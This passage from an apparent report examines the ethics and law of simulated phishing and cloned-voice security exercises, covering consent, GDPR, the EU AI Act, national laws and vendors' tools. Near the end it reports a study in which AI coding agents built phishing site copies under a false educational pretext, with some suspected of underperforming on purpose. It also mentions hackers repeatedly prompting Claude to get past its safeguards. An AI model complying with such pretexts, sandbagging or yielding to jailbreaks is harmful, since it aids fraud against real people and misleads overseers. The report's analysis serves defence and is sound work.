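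The San Diego hospital designed its experiment as a project to improve its own training, and its security, legal and research compliance teams approved it. The outside researchers then asked the university's review board for permission to use the results. The board ruled that this was not human-subjects research, because the data already existed and were anonymous. Ho and colleagues argue, fairly, that their analysis gave nobody extra work and could benefit staff by showing whether the training was worth having. But because of its ruling, the board never had to decide whether the hospital should have deceived its employees.

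Lain and colleagues, whose 2021 trial went furthest, gave three reasons for waiving consent: they could not have observed natural behaviour any other way, the study did not harm participants' welfare, and everyone received a full explanation and a chance to withdraw. The claim about welfare is open to doubt. The researchers count compulsory training as the only consequence of failing, but some groups got warning emails copied to their managers, which many employees would also see as a consequence.

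The researchers later interviewed 25 of the employees for 20 to 30 minutes each. Before each interview, they read out a consent text approved by their review board and obtained explicit agreement. The rules required consent for the interviews but not for the three trick emails, because asking for consent doesn't spoil an interview. Debriefing staff took the company only one email, and an employer could do the same without a university or review board.

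### Four hard cases

#### A parcel notice

Suppose a company tells its staff in January that it sends test emails. In March it sends a random sample of employees a notice from an invented courier about an undelivered parcel.

Standing notice is enough here because the company says nothing false in its own name and anyone would expect this kind of lure from the announcement. Ruohonen and colleagues analyse a similar hypothetical case, in which a university tells staff in advance about three test campaigns and collects only anonymous figures. They find it acceptable by all three standards they apply: duties and rules, the consequences for most people, and the honesty expected of a professional.

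The anonymity matters a great deal because employees who can't suffer any consequences have little to refuse, which makes asking them first less important. If the company starts disciplining people who click, it is using a trick to make decisions about their jobs, and a general announcement in January no longer justifies that. The company should also write to everyone in the sample afterwards, including those who ignored the email, since some may still be expecting the parcel.

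#### A bonus that doesn't exist

Suppose the company has frozen pay, and the test email offers each recipient a $500 bonus. Under standing notice, employees know that some emails are fake, but they haven't been told that their employer will make false promises about money, which only the employer can keep.

The other forms of consent don't help much. Employees who agreed in advance to receive false promises about pay would have good reason to doubt the next true one, so their consent would damage the trust it was supposed to protect. A union could agree on behalf of its members, but unions in Britain and Canada condemned tests like this one. The employer can't count on approval afterwards either, because in several real cases staff became angry when they learned that the offer was a test.

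The company could have made the offer true by paying the bonus to everyone it tested, as the British rail union demanded. Staff would still have been deceived about the link, but not about the money. Testing 400 people this way would cost $200,000. A company unwilling to pay that much can use a less tempting lure.

#### The manager's voice

In the third case, an accounts assistant gets a call from software that imitates her manager's voice and asks her to pay an invoice the same day. This raises a question of consent for the manager, whose voice is imitated, as well as for the assistant, who is deceived.

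The manager has to agree to the use of his voice, and before he does, he needs to know the script, the number of calls, who will hear the recordings and when the company will delete the clone. He is an employee too, so he may find it hard to refuse his own superiors. His consent covers only his voice, and he can't agree on the assistant's behalf to the company deceiving her.

The trials give reason for caution. The company in the 2019–2020 trial cancelled its fake email from the chief executive, and the emails in the 2021 trial did not impersonate any real employee or manager. Bethany and colleagues did imitate the recipient's supervisor, and some of those who entered data said they had talked to their supervisor earlier that day about professional development, the subject of the email. They trusted the email partly because of that conversation, and a familiar voice would exploit such trust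 far more directly.

Standing notice could cover such a call if it explicitly mentioned cloned voices, but the assistant would still be unable to opt out. The company should therefore ask both people individually for consent, through somebody outside their chain of command, and offer an open rehearsal to anyone who declines. Since volunteers may differ from other staff, the company would learn less about the workforce as a whole. It could get a better measurement, without copying anyone's voice, by using an invented voice and pretending to call from head office.

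#### A model that has read the staff's email

In the second phase of Ruohonen and colleagues' imaginary case, the administration finds the first campaigns too simple, so the university's software engineers train a language model on employees' email correspondence. They use it to write a personalized phishing email to each employee, with a link to a copy of the university's website. They record only anonymous figures for clicks and logins, and a substantial number of people fall for the emails.

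Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that this phase is unethical. They find that it breaches duties and professional honesty, mainly because the engineers used private correspondence and probably needed the staff's informed consent. They judge its consequences acceptable, but only because the scenario assumes that the campaigns improved security awareness. If the gains were as small as those in the real trials, that judgment would be much less certain.

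Reporting results anonymously doesn't solve the problem, because the intrusion happens when the employer trains the model on staff emails. The model's phishing messages might then mention somebody's illness or a dispute with a colleague, taken from their mail. Agreeing to simulated phishing doesn't cover this, so staff would need to consent separately to the use of their correspondence before training begins. If the employer asks only at the debriefing, training has already happened, and removing one person's messages might mean training the model again.

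Ruohonen and colleagues think the university could have fixed the problems with relatively little effort. This seems optimistic, because an email has at least two owners. If Anna agrees to the use of her mailbox and Ben does not, her mailbox still contains everything Ben wrote to her, along with messages from students and outsiders whom nobody asked. A works council could agree for Anna and Ben, but not for the outsiders. The engineers would have to remove messages from anyone who hadn't consented, which could leave them with very little data.

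An employer that says it needs access to private mail to make a test realistic should first look at how little personal information the successful emails used. The fake supervisor's request at Bethany's university used only one fact about the recipient, their supervisor's name, which anyone could find in the public directory.

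## Cloned voices, personal data and the law

If a manager agrees to have their voice cloned for a simulated call, the software can make them appear to say anything. To make the call convincing, the employer also needs information about the manager and the employee who answers. The call then leaves a record of how that employee behaved.

### What an executive agrees to

An executive who speaks on earnings calls or at conferences has published enough audio for a voice clone, but agreeing to be recorded doesn't give permission for one. A general promise to support security training isn't enough permission either, because the same clone could ask for an invoice payment in one script and hint at redundancies in another, and the executive would have to face the staff who believed it. The agreement should therefore name the scripts, the channel, the staff who may get the calls, and the date on which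 permission ends.

Storage needs its own terms because a clone consists of the voice samples, the model built from them, the audio that the model produces, and any recordings of the calls. The employer and its vendor may each hold copies. A promise to delete "the recordings" could leave the model in place, which is the part a thief would want. Since an executive can record a new sample in minutes, there is little reason to keep a model for next year's exercise. Adaptive Security's *Deepfake Awareness Training for Executives* (2026), a vendor's guide rather than a statement of the law, says that ethical simulations depend on written consent, set retention periods and published conditions for stopping.

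The executive also needs to be able to withdraw permission. The vendor should then cancel any pending calls, delete the voice samples and the model, and confirm this in writing. Permission should end automatically when the executive leaves the company, since few people want a former employer to keep a working copy of their voice.

The agreement should also settle what the executive does when staff phone to check. If 200 employees get the call and 60% follow the rule to check, the executive will get 120 calls. Someone has to answer them, and whoever does should not confirm the request, because that would teach staff that checking doesn't work.

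### Colleagues, customers and brands

A team leader can't refuse to be cloned as easily as a chief executive can, and has to work closely with the people the clone deceives. An exercise modelled on the Arup meeting would involve cloning several people, each of whom would have to agree separately. If one refuses, the employer should rewrite the scene without them rather than build the clone from public video.

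Customers are a harder case because they have no reason to agree to being impersonated and the employer has no authority over them. An employee who handles the test correctly will phone the real customer, who then learns that somebody is impersonating them. Inventing a customer avoids these problems and still tests whether staff follow the payment procedure.

Fake emails that carry the logo of a company such as SAP or PayPal raise questions of trademark law. In *Phishing-Kampagnen zur Mitarbeiter-Awareness*, a German analysis of security, law and human factors, Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm (2020) think an exercise might avoid infringement if it runs entirely inside the employer's own network, uses fake web pages that can be reached only from inside, and serves no commercial purpose of its own. Many vendors send the emails and host the pages themselves, so an employer that uses a vendor can't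 assume that this argument covers it.

### What a tailored message needs, and what the log reveals

To tailor an attack, criminals look for someone who can approve a payment or reset an account. According to Adaptive Security, they then use company websites, LinkedIn profiles and conference recordings to study reporting lines, travel schedules and writing habits. An employer already holds most of this information in its staff directory and calendars, but employees supplied it for payroll and meetings, not so the company could time a fake call for when their manager is on a plane.

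Using employees' public posts is more intrusive. If a lure mentions an employee's marathon or her new baby, she learns that the security team or its vendor has been reading her social media.

The exercise then creates new data about each worker. In *Arbeitsrechtliche Risikoabschätzung*, Hey, Ortner and colleagues assessed a planned secret test at a university hospital in northern Germany, before the EU's current data protection law applied. The software would log the employee's account or email address, the workstation, the kind of reaction, and its start and end times. Help-desk staff, who knew about the test, would note the questions employees asked.

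Adaptive Security's *Deepfake Awareness Training Scenarios* (2026) recommends logging whether employees who receive a simulated call continue the conversation, hand over data or agree to move to another channel, and how long they take to report it. An employer can also learn things from such a log that it never set out to learn. For example, an employee who falls for an offer of a salary advance may need money, and one who clicks a link at 11 p.m. was probably working late.

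The log can also be wrong, as it was at San Diego, where the mail system followed links that employees hadn't clicked. Removing names may not protect people in small groups. If a report shows that all five members of the payroll team failed, everyone knows who they are. Volkamer and colleagues therefore count results as fully anonymous only if nobody can trace them to a department or team.

### Data protection in the EU

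The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whenever an employer processes information about identifiable people, including what they have posted publicly. The employer needs one of six lawful bases, and consent is usually a poor choice for testing employees. Consent must be freely given, and according to the GDPR's preamble it is unreliable where there is a clear imbalance of power. EU regulators regard employment as the standard example. Volkamer and colleagues add that employees who gave valid consent would know enough about the test to spoil it and could withdraw at any time.

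Consent works better for the person imitated than for the workers tested. The executive knows about the exercise in advance and can refuse without spoiling it, because the employer can imitate somebody else or no one. Consent is still doubtful for junior managers, who depend on the employer as much as the workers do.

For the tested staff, a private employer will probably rely on its "legitimate interests". This basis involves three steps:

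1. The employer must have a lawful interest, and the GDPR's preamble names network security as one.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, so a less intrusive method that works as well rules it out.
3. The interest must outweigh the employees' rights, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

The field trials matter most in judging necessity, the second step. A monthly test with named results is hard to call necessary when an anonymous sample is enough for measuring and the gains from teaching are so small. Public bodies can't rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their official tasks, so a state hospital or university would normally need a basis in other legislation.

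Employers also have to tell people what they collect and why, but they don't have to announce the date of a test. A standing notice can cover the kinds of simulation, what data the employer collects, how long it keeps the data, and who sees it. Volkamer and colleagues conclude that after the campaign the employer must also give everyone it tested a full explanation, including what it collected and what rights they have. San Diego's practice of telling most staff nothing would be risky in Europe. If a programme runs for years, staff will also learn from each explanation to expect another test.

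Employers must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, before processing personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. EU regulators list nine warning signs and generally expect an assessment when two are present. A cloned-voice exercise has at least three, because it evaluates people, uses new technology and concerns employees, whom regulators count as vulnerable because they depend on their employer. Where appropriate, the employer should seek the views of staff or their representatives, which it can do without revealing the date of the exercise.

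It is unclear whether the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data covers voice clones or records of who clicked on a lure. The protection applies to biometric data processed to identify somebody. A voice clone captures the features that make a voice recognisable, but its purpose is to imitate a person rather than identify one, so the extra rules may not apply. The protection also covers health information. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data which reveal sensitive facts only indirectly can qualify, so a record of who clicked on a lure about a medical condition might qualify too.

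### The duty to disclose deepfakes

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is a more serious obstacle to undisclosed exercises. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left most of Article 50 on schedule, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

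Two duties in Article 50 apply to an exercise with a cloned voice. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Providers, who develop the system, must design it so that people know when they are talking to a machine. Both duties require that people get this information by the time they are first exposed to the content or start the interaction, so telling an employee at the end of the call that it was a test is too late.

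The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define deepfakes broadly. One example is a realistic video of a synthetic chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results, whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone. Invented people also count if they look or sound as though they could exist. An employer that replaces a manager's cloned voice with that of an invented caller from head office would therefore no longer need the manager's consent, but would still have to meet the transparency obligations.

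Applied to common exercises, the guidelines lead to roughly these results:

| Exercise | Must the employee learn at the time that AI is involved? |
|---|---|
| AI-written email that staff review and send | Probably not |
| AI agent that sends emails and answers replies | Yes |
| Human caller reading an AI-written script | Probably not |
| Recorded deepfake voice message or video | Yes |
| AI caller with a cloned or invented voice | Yes, under both duties |

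Emails face fewer restrictions because the deepfake rule covers only images, audio and video. The separate rule on AI-written text applies to text published to inform the public, and the Commission doesn't treat internal company messages as published.

#### Could a secret exercise still comply?

An employer's standing notice about its use of AI may not satisfy the disclosure duty. The Commission allows earlier disclosure but rejects general statements, such as a notice that a website's services use AI, and information buried in terms of use. The duty also applies to each deepfake and each person exposed to it, so an announcement in January that some calls may be fake would probably not cover a particular call in March. The employer could reply that staff who have read the notice no longer expect every call to be authentic, so the call isn't a deepfake in the legal sense, but the test works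 only if the employee believes the voice.

The Act has a lighter rule for fiction and satire, but only where the audience can plainly see that the work is fictional or satirical. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for preventing or investigating crime. The European Commission extends this exception to public authorities other than the police. A company that wants to prevent fraud has no such authorisation, though a government could pass a law to provide it.

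The Act gives scientific research more freedom. It excludes systems developed and put into service solely for research, and the guidelines give the example of researchers testing whether people can tell machine speech from human speech. A university might therefore be able to run the missing trial of AI-made calls without disclosure if it used software built for that purpose. The exclusion would probably not apply if the researchers used a vendor's commercial product.

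On this reading, an AI-voiced exercise that works only if undisclosed can't comply with Article 50. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act lists its exceptions and security training isn't among them, so an employer who argues that the exercise shares Article 50's aim of reducing impersonation and fraud has a reasonable case for changing the law but a weak one for ignoring it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small firms. Any employee can complain to the authorities.

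The Act also covers employers outside the EU if they direct the calls at staff inside it, such as a London head office that rings its Dublin accounts department with a cloned voice. Hiring a vendor may not shift the responsibility. CanIPhish's *AI Transparency Statement* describes the vendor as a "responsible AI deployer", but that is the company's own reading. Under the guidelines, a deployer is whoever decides whether and how to use the system, so an employer that orders a cloned-voice exercise is probably one too.

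Disclosure alone doesn't make an exercise lawful. The GDPR and national laws that protect a person's image and voice still apply to the person imitated. The AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a simulated caller isn't allowed to detect that an employee sounds frightened and press harder. The Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems cover employment, according to Net Influencer's trade article *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, so software that scores staff on their behaviour may count as high-risk. Employers have until December 2027 to prepare for these rules.

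### Germany and its works councils

German employers also need the works council's agreement, under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, to introduce technical systems for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so simulation software that logs who clicked is covered. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

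Volkamer and colleagues conclude that employers must involve the works council at least when results are only pseudonymised, meaning a code replaces each name but someone could still trace the code back to the person. The council also has a say in how the employer carries out training, even if nobody counts the results. It can bargain over the period of the exercise, the choice of employees and the criteria for judging them. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also had the right to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

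In 2020 Volkamer and colleagues thought that a written works agreement could replace individual consent as the legal basis if it did not substantially lower the level of data protection. The Court of Justice narrowed this option in its "Workday" ruling of December 2024, about a company that used employees' data to test personnel software. The court held that works agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements. The law firm CMS writes in its commentary *EuGH* that an agreement can't legitimise processing that the GDPR forbids, and that data protection as such lies outside the works council's right of co-determination. A council can therefore block a dashboard because it monitors staff, but it can't authorise one that breaks the GDPR. Nor can it waive the AI Act's duty to disclose.

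German law also protects both the manager whose voice is cloned and the employee who takes the call. Hey and colleagues describe a constitutional right of personality, which employers must balance against their own interest in security, with neither taking automatic precedence. In some circumstances this right protects people from having words falsely attributed to them, so a manager could rely on it if the clone went beyond the agreed script. The right also covers the spoken word at work, and the Criminal Code makes recording a private conversation without authorisation an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. An employer that records its test calls without the employees' permission therefore takes a far greater risk than one that only notes whether they refused.

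### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the same lawful bases and impact assessments apply. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Employers should tell workers about the nature and extent of any monitoring and the reasons for it, and they can rarely rely on consent because employers hold more power than workers. The regulator accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime or gross misconduct, and expects senior management to authorise it.

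If the employer has told staff what kinds of test it runs and what it records, a test isn't necessarily covert in this sense just because they don't know its date. Without that notice, a test that logs named results looks much more like covert monitoring. A general wish to test the workforce would be a weak justification for it, because nobody is under suspicion.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 may help employers, because it creates a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including preventing crime, that an organisation doesn't have to weigh against people's rights. It is unsettled whether this covers a simulated fraud, because the simulation prevents crime only indirectly. The employer would also still have to show that the processing is necessary.

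The UK has no equivalent of Article 50. English law also has no general right in one's own voice or face, so a manager whose employer cloned hers without permission would probably have to rely mainly on data protection law. British employers therefore have more freedom than their EU competitors to use cloned voices in exercises, with fewer specific protections for the managers whose voices they clone.

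### The United States

American employers mostly face state laws, which differ in what they protect. Many laws on the use of a person's likeness target advertising. California's, for example, covers a voice or photograph used to sell something. It doesn't clearly cover an internal test call, but it might cover a vendor's sales demonstration that plays an executive's cloned voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly covers simulated voices and makes it unlawful to offer them to the public without permission, though a call to one employee probably wouldn't count as public.

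A California law in force since 2025 is a better model for the executive's agreement. It makes a contract clause unenforceable if the clause allows a digital replica to replace work a person would otherwise have done, lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and was agreed without a lawyer or union representing the person. A test call probably doesn't replace anyone's work, but employers anywhere could adopt the same standard.

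Illinois has the best-known biometric law, which covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. A company must explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Unlike the GDPR, the Illinois law lets employers make the release a condition of employment, so a release whose validity would be doubtful in Europe can be valid in Illinois.

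Whether a clone contains a "voiceprint" is unsettled, as in Europe. Cloning software turns a voice into a set of numbers, as speaker-recognition software does, but uses them to imitate the speaker rather than identify them. Damages depend mostly on who is covered. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and since 2024 repeated collection by the same method has counted as one violation per person. Six cloned managers could therefore claim at most $30,000 in total. If the software also took voiceprints of 2,000 employees who answered the calls, those employees could claim between $2 million and $10 million.

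Recording test calls can break state law. Federal law requires only one party to a call to consent to recording, but California and about ten other states generally require everyone's consent. California allows claims of $5,000 per violation, so 500 recorded test calls could cost an employer $2.5 million. It's unclear whether a notice in the staff handbook counts as consent. It's also unclear whether a vendor whose software conducts the call is a party to it or an outsider listening in. California courts have disagreed on that question in cases about other call software. The employer can avoid most of these problems by logging only the outcome of each call.

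In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so automated calls that use them generally need the recipient's prior consent when made to mobile phones. Damages start at $500 per call. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the commission's interpretations of the act, so a court could reject the ruling. An employer can avoid this uncertainty by calling desk phones or by getting each employee's consent before testing them on their mobile.

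## Vendors that build impersonation tools

Simulating an attack with a cloned voice requires voice software, scripts for several channels and a system for recording results, so an employer that wants to run one will probably buy the tools from a training company. In designing those tools, the company decides much of what the law leaves open, such as who can order a call and how long the copy of a manager's voice is kept.

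### What they offer

Hoxhunt's *Deepfake training* describes a fake video meeting. The employee gets an email that seems to come from a colleague or an executive, inviting them to a call on Teams, Google Meet or Zoom. On the call, an avatar cloned from a real person at the company asks the employee to click a link in the chat. Anyone who clicks it lands on a page explaining that they failed a simulation. The customer chooses whom to imitate and whom to target, such as finance staff or executives' assistants. Hoxhunt can also show the fake meeting inside its training software without tricking anyone first, which comes close to the open rehearsal that no trial has yet tested.

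Doppel's *Deepfake Simulations for Security Awareness* (2026) describes software that holds live conversations by phone, Teams, Zoom, text message and Telegram, and adapts when the employee hesitates or asks a question. A "Helpdesk Mode" extends the simulations to outside contact centres, because attackers often get passwords reset there. Doppel also keeps a profile of each employee, with a risk score, the current run of failures, response speed, and a summary in which a language model recommends the next simulation.

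Adaptive Security's *Deepfake Simulation Exercises* (2026) ranks exercises that copy a company's actual leaders highest, with the copies made from earnings calls, conference talks and LinkedIn videos. If the employee doubts the cloned voice, an email from the same fake executive confirms the request. An exercise can also take over the second channel the employee uses to check. That might expose a real weakness, such as a chat account that an attacker could hijack. But if the exercise fakes a channel that would be safe in real life, it teaches staff that checking is pointless.

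Keepnet's *What Is Deepfake Phishing Simulation?* covers voice, video and text messages. Keepnet advertises more than 32,000 phishing templates, support for 60 languages, and a free one-time deepfake simulation for prospective customers.

### GoPhish and the problem of dual use

Software that imitates attacks well is bound to be dual-use, meaning it can serve both defence and attack. The best-documented example is GoPhish, a free, open-source program that sends simulated phishing emails and records who clicks. Yeng and colleagues used it to test the Norwegian hospital's staff, but anyone can download it and run it on their own server.

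In October 2024 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported that an unknown attacker had used GoPhish to email Russian speakers. The emails led to documents and web pages that installed remote-control programs on victims' computers. The attacker disguised some of the files as the app for VK, a popular Russian social network.

UNC1151, a suspected state-sponsored group, also appears to have used GoPhish. *Ghostwriter Update*, a 2021 report by the security company Mandiant, attributes to the group an email sent with GoPhish to a Ukrainian journalist in March 2020, with a link to a fake login page. The group had targeted thousands of accounts since 2017. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, still counts it among the most active groups it monitors, though this doesn't show that the group still uses GoPhish.

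Another such tool is Evilginx, which is open-source and made for imitating attackers. IC3's *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra Collaboration* (2026), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in other countries, describes how a group known as Laundry Bear used a modified version to steal passwords and login sessions. The group did this through what looked like the registration page of a European defence conference. The agencies say its reliance on such tools, and on AI for simple programming, probably indicates that it lacks advanced skills.

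Public tools made for defenders help attackers, including some who might have struggled to write their own. It's much less clear how many attacks that use these tools would have failed without them, since software that sends a convincing email isn't hard to replace.

### How a commercial product could do harm

Unlike GoPhish, a commercial product has an owner who can refuse a customer. A criminal could still pose as the security department of a real company. Identity checks would stop some impostors, but IC3 notes that Laundry Bear often uses fabricated identities and rents servers from a range of providers, including some that verify their customers.

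A criminal could also take over a genuine customer's account. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, reported that attackers had hijacked an account at Constant Contact, an email marketing service, to pose as a US government organisation and send malicious links. A hijacked account at a simulation vendor could be more dangerous, because the customer has probably set its mail filter to let the vendor's messages through.

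A dishonest insider on the customer's security team or at the vendor could order a real attack and label it an exercise. If an employee complained, the insider could say it was a test. This risk is inferred from how the products work, not from a known case.

The data that vendors store is a separate risk, because a thief could use it without running any exercises. An executive can't replace a stolen voice the way a company can replace a stolen password within minutes. Records of which employees fail exercises may be even more useful to a thief. Suppose ordinary employees fall for a tailored message 10% of the time, and those with the worst records fall for it 50% of the time. An attacker who has the list needs five messages for a 97% chance of at least one victim, while an attacker without it needs 33. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of reporting the message, the chance of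 at least one report is 23% with five messages and 82% with 33. A profile like Doppel's, which breaks behaviour down by channel and recommends what to try next, would be more useful to the thief than a list of names.

Finally, attackers can skip the vendors and ask a general AI model for help by pretending the work is for training. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, asked 40 AI coding agents to copy a website, falsely claiming an educational purpose. They report that none refused. Using each model cost at most $1.70.

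But the models that were willing to make copies weren't always able to. Of the 37 models in the published results, 16 never produced a page that could be displayed, including all five from Meta's open Llama family. Only four models, all from OpenAI, made copies that scored above a third on a scale where the best copy counts as 100%. Malloy and Tegawende also suspect that some models may have done poor work on purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 used so little text that it may barely have attempted the task. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more capable and, in some cases, have stronger safeguards.

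Criminals also try to use AI models directly. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic said it had blocked hackers who tried to use its Claude model to draft tailored phishing emails, some of whom prompted it repeatedly to get past its safeguards.

### What AI developers allow

A vendor that uses another company's AI model has to follow that company's terms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions simulated phishing in its general policy, so the vendor has to work out which of the broader bans apply.

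Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids generating content for phishing or social engineering, including websites that mimic real ones. It also forbids impersonating real people to convince someone that they are dealing with a human. The policy allows security testing that the system's owner has authorised, but this exception appears only in the section on breaking into computer systems, not in those that ban phishing and impersonation. An employer can clearly authorise a test of its mail server, but the policy doesn't settle whether the employer can authorise deceiving the people who use that server.

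Another clause forbids building or selling tools for "scaled impersonation". Anthropic probably had public influence campaigns in mind, because the same section lists fake reviews and networks of fake accounts, but the literal wording could also cover a company that sells voice-cloned calls.

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for looser restrictions. Verified users get one of several levels of access, including one for authorised penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. The general policy still applies in full after approval, so verification removes some automatic blocks without making simulated phishing clearly permissible. In one user's account, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked while using Claude and then approved a few days after registering.

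OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also ban using a person's voice or image without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A manager's consent to the use of their voice would satisfy the second rule, but a simulated call in that voice would still deceive the employee who answers it. OpenAI can grant exceptions to individual partners in return for safeguards, and a vendor of deceptive calls would seem to need one. OpenAI says its separate rules for ChatGPT agent, its software for carrying out tasks online, mention phishing explicitly and prohibit concealing the role of AI.

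The profiles might also violate OpenAI's ban on evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, since each is a model-written summary of how an employee responds to pressure.

Both companies may tolerate authorised exercises in practice. A buyer can find out by asking the vendor which models it uses and whether their developers have approved this use in writing. The vendor may run an open model on its own servers, where no developer monitors its use, and the vendor is then entirely responsible for the safeguards.

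### Do vendors add much to what criminals have?

Vendors' impersonation tools arguably give criminals little they don't already have. Free tools for sending phishing emails already exist, and Adaptive Security itself points out that public recordings provide everything needed to copy an executive. It cites a voice system that OpenAI previewed in 2024, which needed only a 15-second sample. The Arup fraudsters needed only a recorded video, not software that could hold a conversation. Buying from a vendor would also mean signing a contract, paying through a traceable account and leaving a record of every call.

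The argument that vendors add much to what attackers can already do depends on how much work their products save. These products combine a cloned voice, a script that adapts to the listener and follow-up messages on other channels. A skilled group could assemble all this itself, but someone without skills may still find it hard, since the copied websites in Malloy and Tegawende's test were mostly poor. Doppel's customers can also turn the wording and landing page of a live attack into an exercise with one click, which would give anyone misusing the product a supply of lures that criminals have already chosen to use.

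Trusted sending routes are harder to get for free. When Yeng and colleagues first sent their GoPhish email, the hospital's mail provider marked it as spam, and staff received it only after the provider agreed to let it through. Criminals also put effort into gaining this kind of trust. Cloudflare's *Attackers abusing Proofpoint & Intermedia link wrapping to deliver phishing payloads* describes attackers who used hijacked accounts to disguise their links as ones a security company had processed, which people are more likely to click.

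This advantage mainly helps insiders and people who hijack accounts, because only the target's own administrators can grant an exemption from its mail filter. An impostor posing as a customer wouldn't have one. But phone calls don't go through a mail filter, so an impostor who fooled a vendor could use its software to call almost anyone.

A criminal who uses a vendor also gains an appearance of legality that homemade tools would not provide. An employee who reports a strange call may be told that the company has hired a firm to make such calls, and the vendor's staff may see nothing odd in an order to imitate a chief executive.

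The disagreement turns on a few facts that somebody could establish:

- how often criminals have misused vendors' accounts, which vendors and police could report without naming customers
- whether a stranger with forged papers can get a vendor to call people at a company the stranger doesn't control, which hired testers could try
- how many volunteers give in to a vendor's caller, compared with one that a person of ordinary skill builds from public tools in a week
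- how well vendors protect stored voice models and records of failures, which an outside audit could examine

If the homemade caller did nearly as well as a vendor's, vendors would add little for anyone able to spend a week building one. A large gap would make checks on customers much more important. On the present evidence, well-organised criminals probably gain little from a vendor's voice software, and unskilled ones might gain more. But no public tool can supply the records of which workers fail, because those exist only where an employer has run the exercises and kept the results.

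### Which safeguards would work

| Safeguard | What it could stop | What it would miss | What vendors say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who the customer is | Careless impostors | Forged identities, hijacked accounts, insiders | Hoxhunt, Doppel and Keepnet describe no check |
| Proof of control over the target's email domain | Emails to another company's staff | Phone calls, hijacked accounts, insiders | Hoxhunt, Doppel and Keepnet describe no such proof |
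| Proof that the imitated person consents | Unauthorised clones | Misuse of an authorised clone | Adaptive Security calls written consent a prerequisite; Keepnet tells buyers to look for consent management |
| Limits on targets and requests | Calls to outsiders, theft of real passwords | Damage within the limits | Keepnet advises against using real passwords, bank details or transfers |
| Logs of who ordered each exercise | Insiders who fear being caught | The first attack | Doppel and Keepnet describe logs of employees' behaviour, not of who ordered what |
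| Deleting voice models and results | Later thefts | Copies already stolen | Keepnet advises collecting only necessary data; Doppel doesn't mention deletion |

Nothing in the last column is verified. Most of it is advice to customers, which the software may not enforce. Hoxhunt, Doppel and Keepnet cite no outside audit of their safeguards. They may do more to prevent misuse in their contracts and sign-up procedures than they advertise, but a buyer shouldn't assume so.

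Proof of control over a domain is the easiest to require. The vendor gives the customer a code to publish in the domain's settings, which only its administrators can change, and sends no emails until the code appears. Phone numbers have no equivalent. A vendor could call only numbers from the directory of a customer whose domain it has checked, but an insider could add a number to the directory. A second person at the customer should therefore approve each list of targets, as with large payments. The contractor should also approve calls to outside contact centres, since it employs the people who answer.

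If a vendor clones an executive's voice from public recordings, the executive needn't take part, and the only evidence of consent is a document that anybody could sign. The vendor could instead accept only a new recording in which the executive names the exercise and agrees to it. Because a clone could also speak those words, the vendor should make the recording during a call it places to the company's published number.

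Recording who ordered each exercise discourages misuse, but recording who failed creates data that thieves could target. Vendors could keep the order records for years and delete the failure records, or at least the names in them, within weeks. Keepnet advises collecting only what is needed, which is hard to reconcile with its promise of risk scores and long-term trends. Doppel's profiles also depend on keeping the data, because they track each employee from one exercise to the next.

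Employers can test some of a vendor's safeguards before signing a contract. They can try to add a target outside their own domain, ask to clone an executive without supplying proof of consent, and request a voice model a week after it was deleted. A vendor that allows any of these lacks adequate safeguards.

### What vendors gain from fear and from good news

Vendors sell more when customers feel threatened, and their choice of statistics reflects this. Adaptive Security cites a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research firm, in which 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack in the past year. Keepnet cites Gartner research from 2026 in which 35% had been affected by deepfake incidents. Both figures may be right, because an attack that fails affects nobody, but each company quotes only one. Hoxhunt says in its own report that AI-generated phishing grew about 14-fold in a single month,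 from under 5% to 56% of detected attacks, though the jump might partly reflect changes in what it detects or whom it monitors.

All three also use the Arup case to sell simulations. Adaptive Security says its most advanced type of exercise, which reacts to the employee in real time, mirrors that attack. But the Arup meeting was a recording that did not react to the employee, and a call back to the real finance chief would have exposed it.

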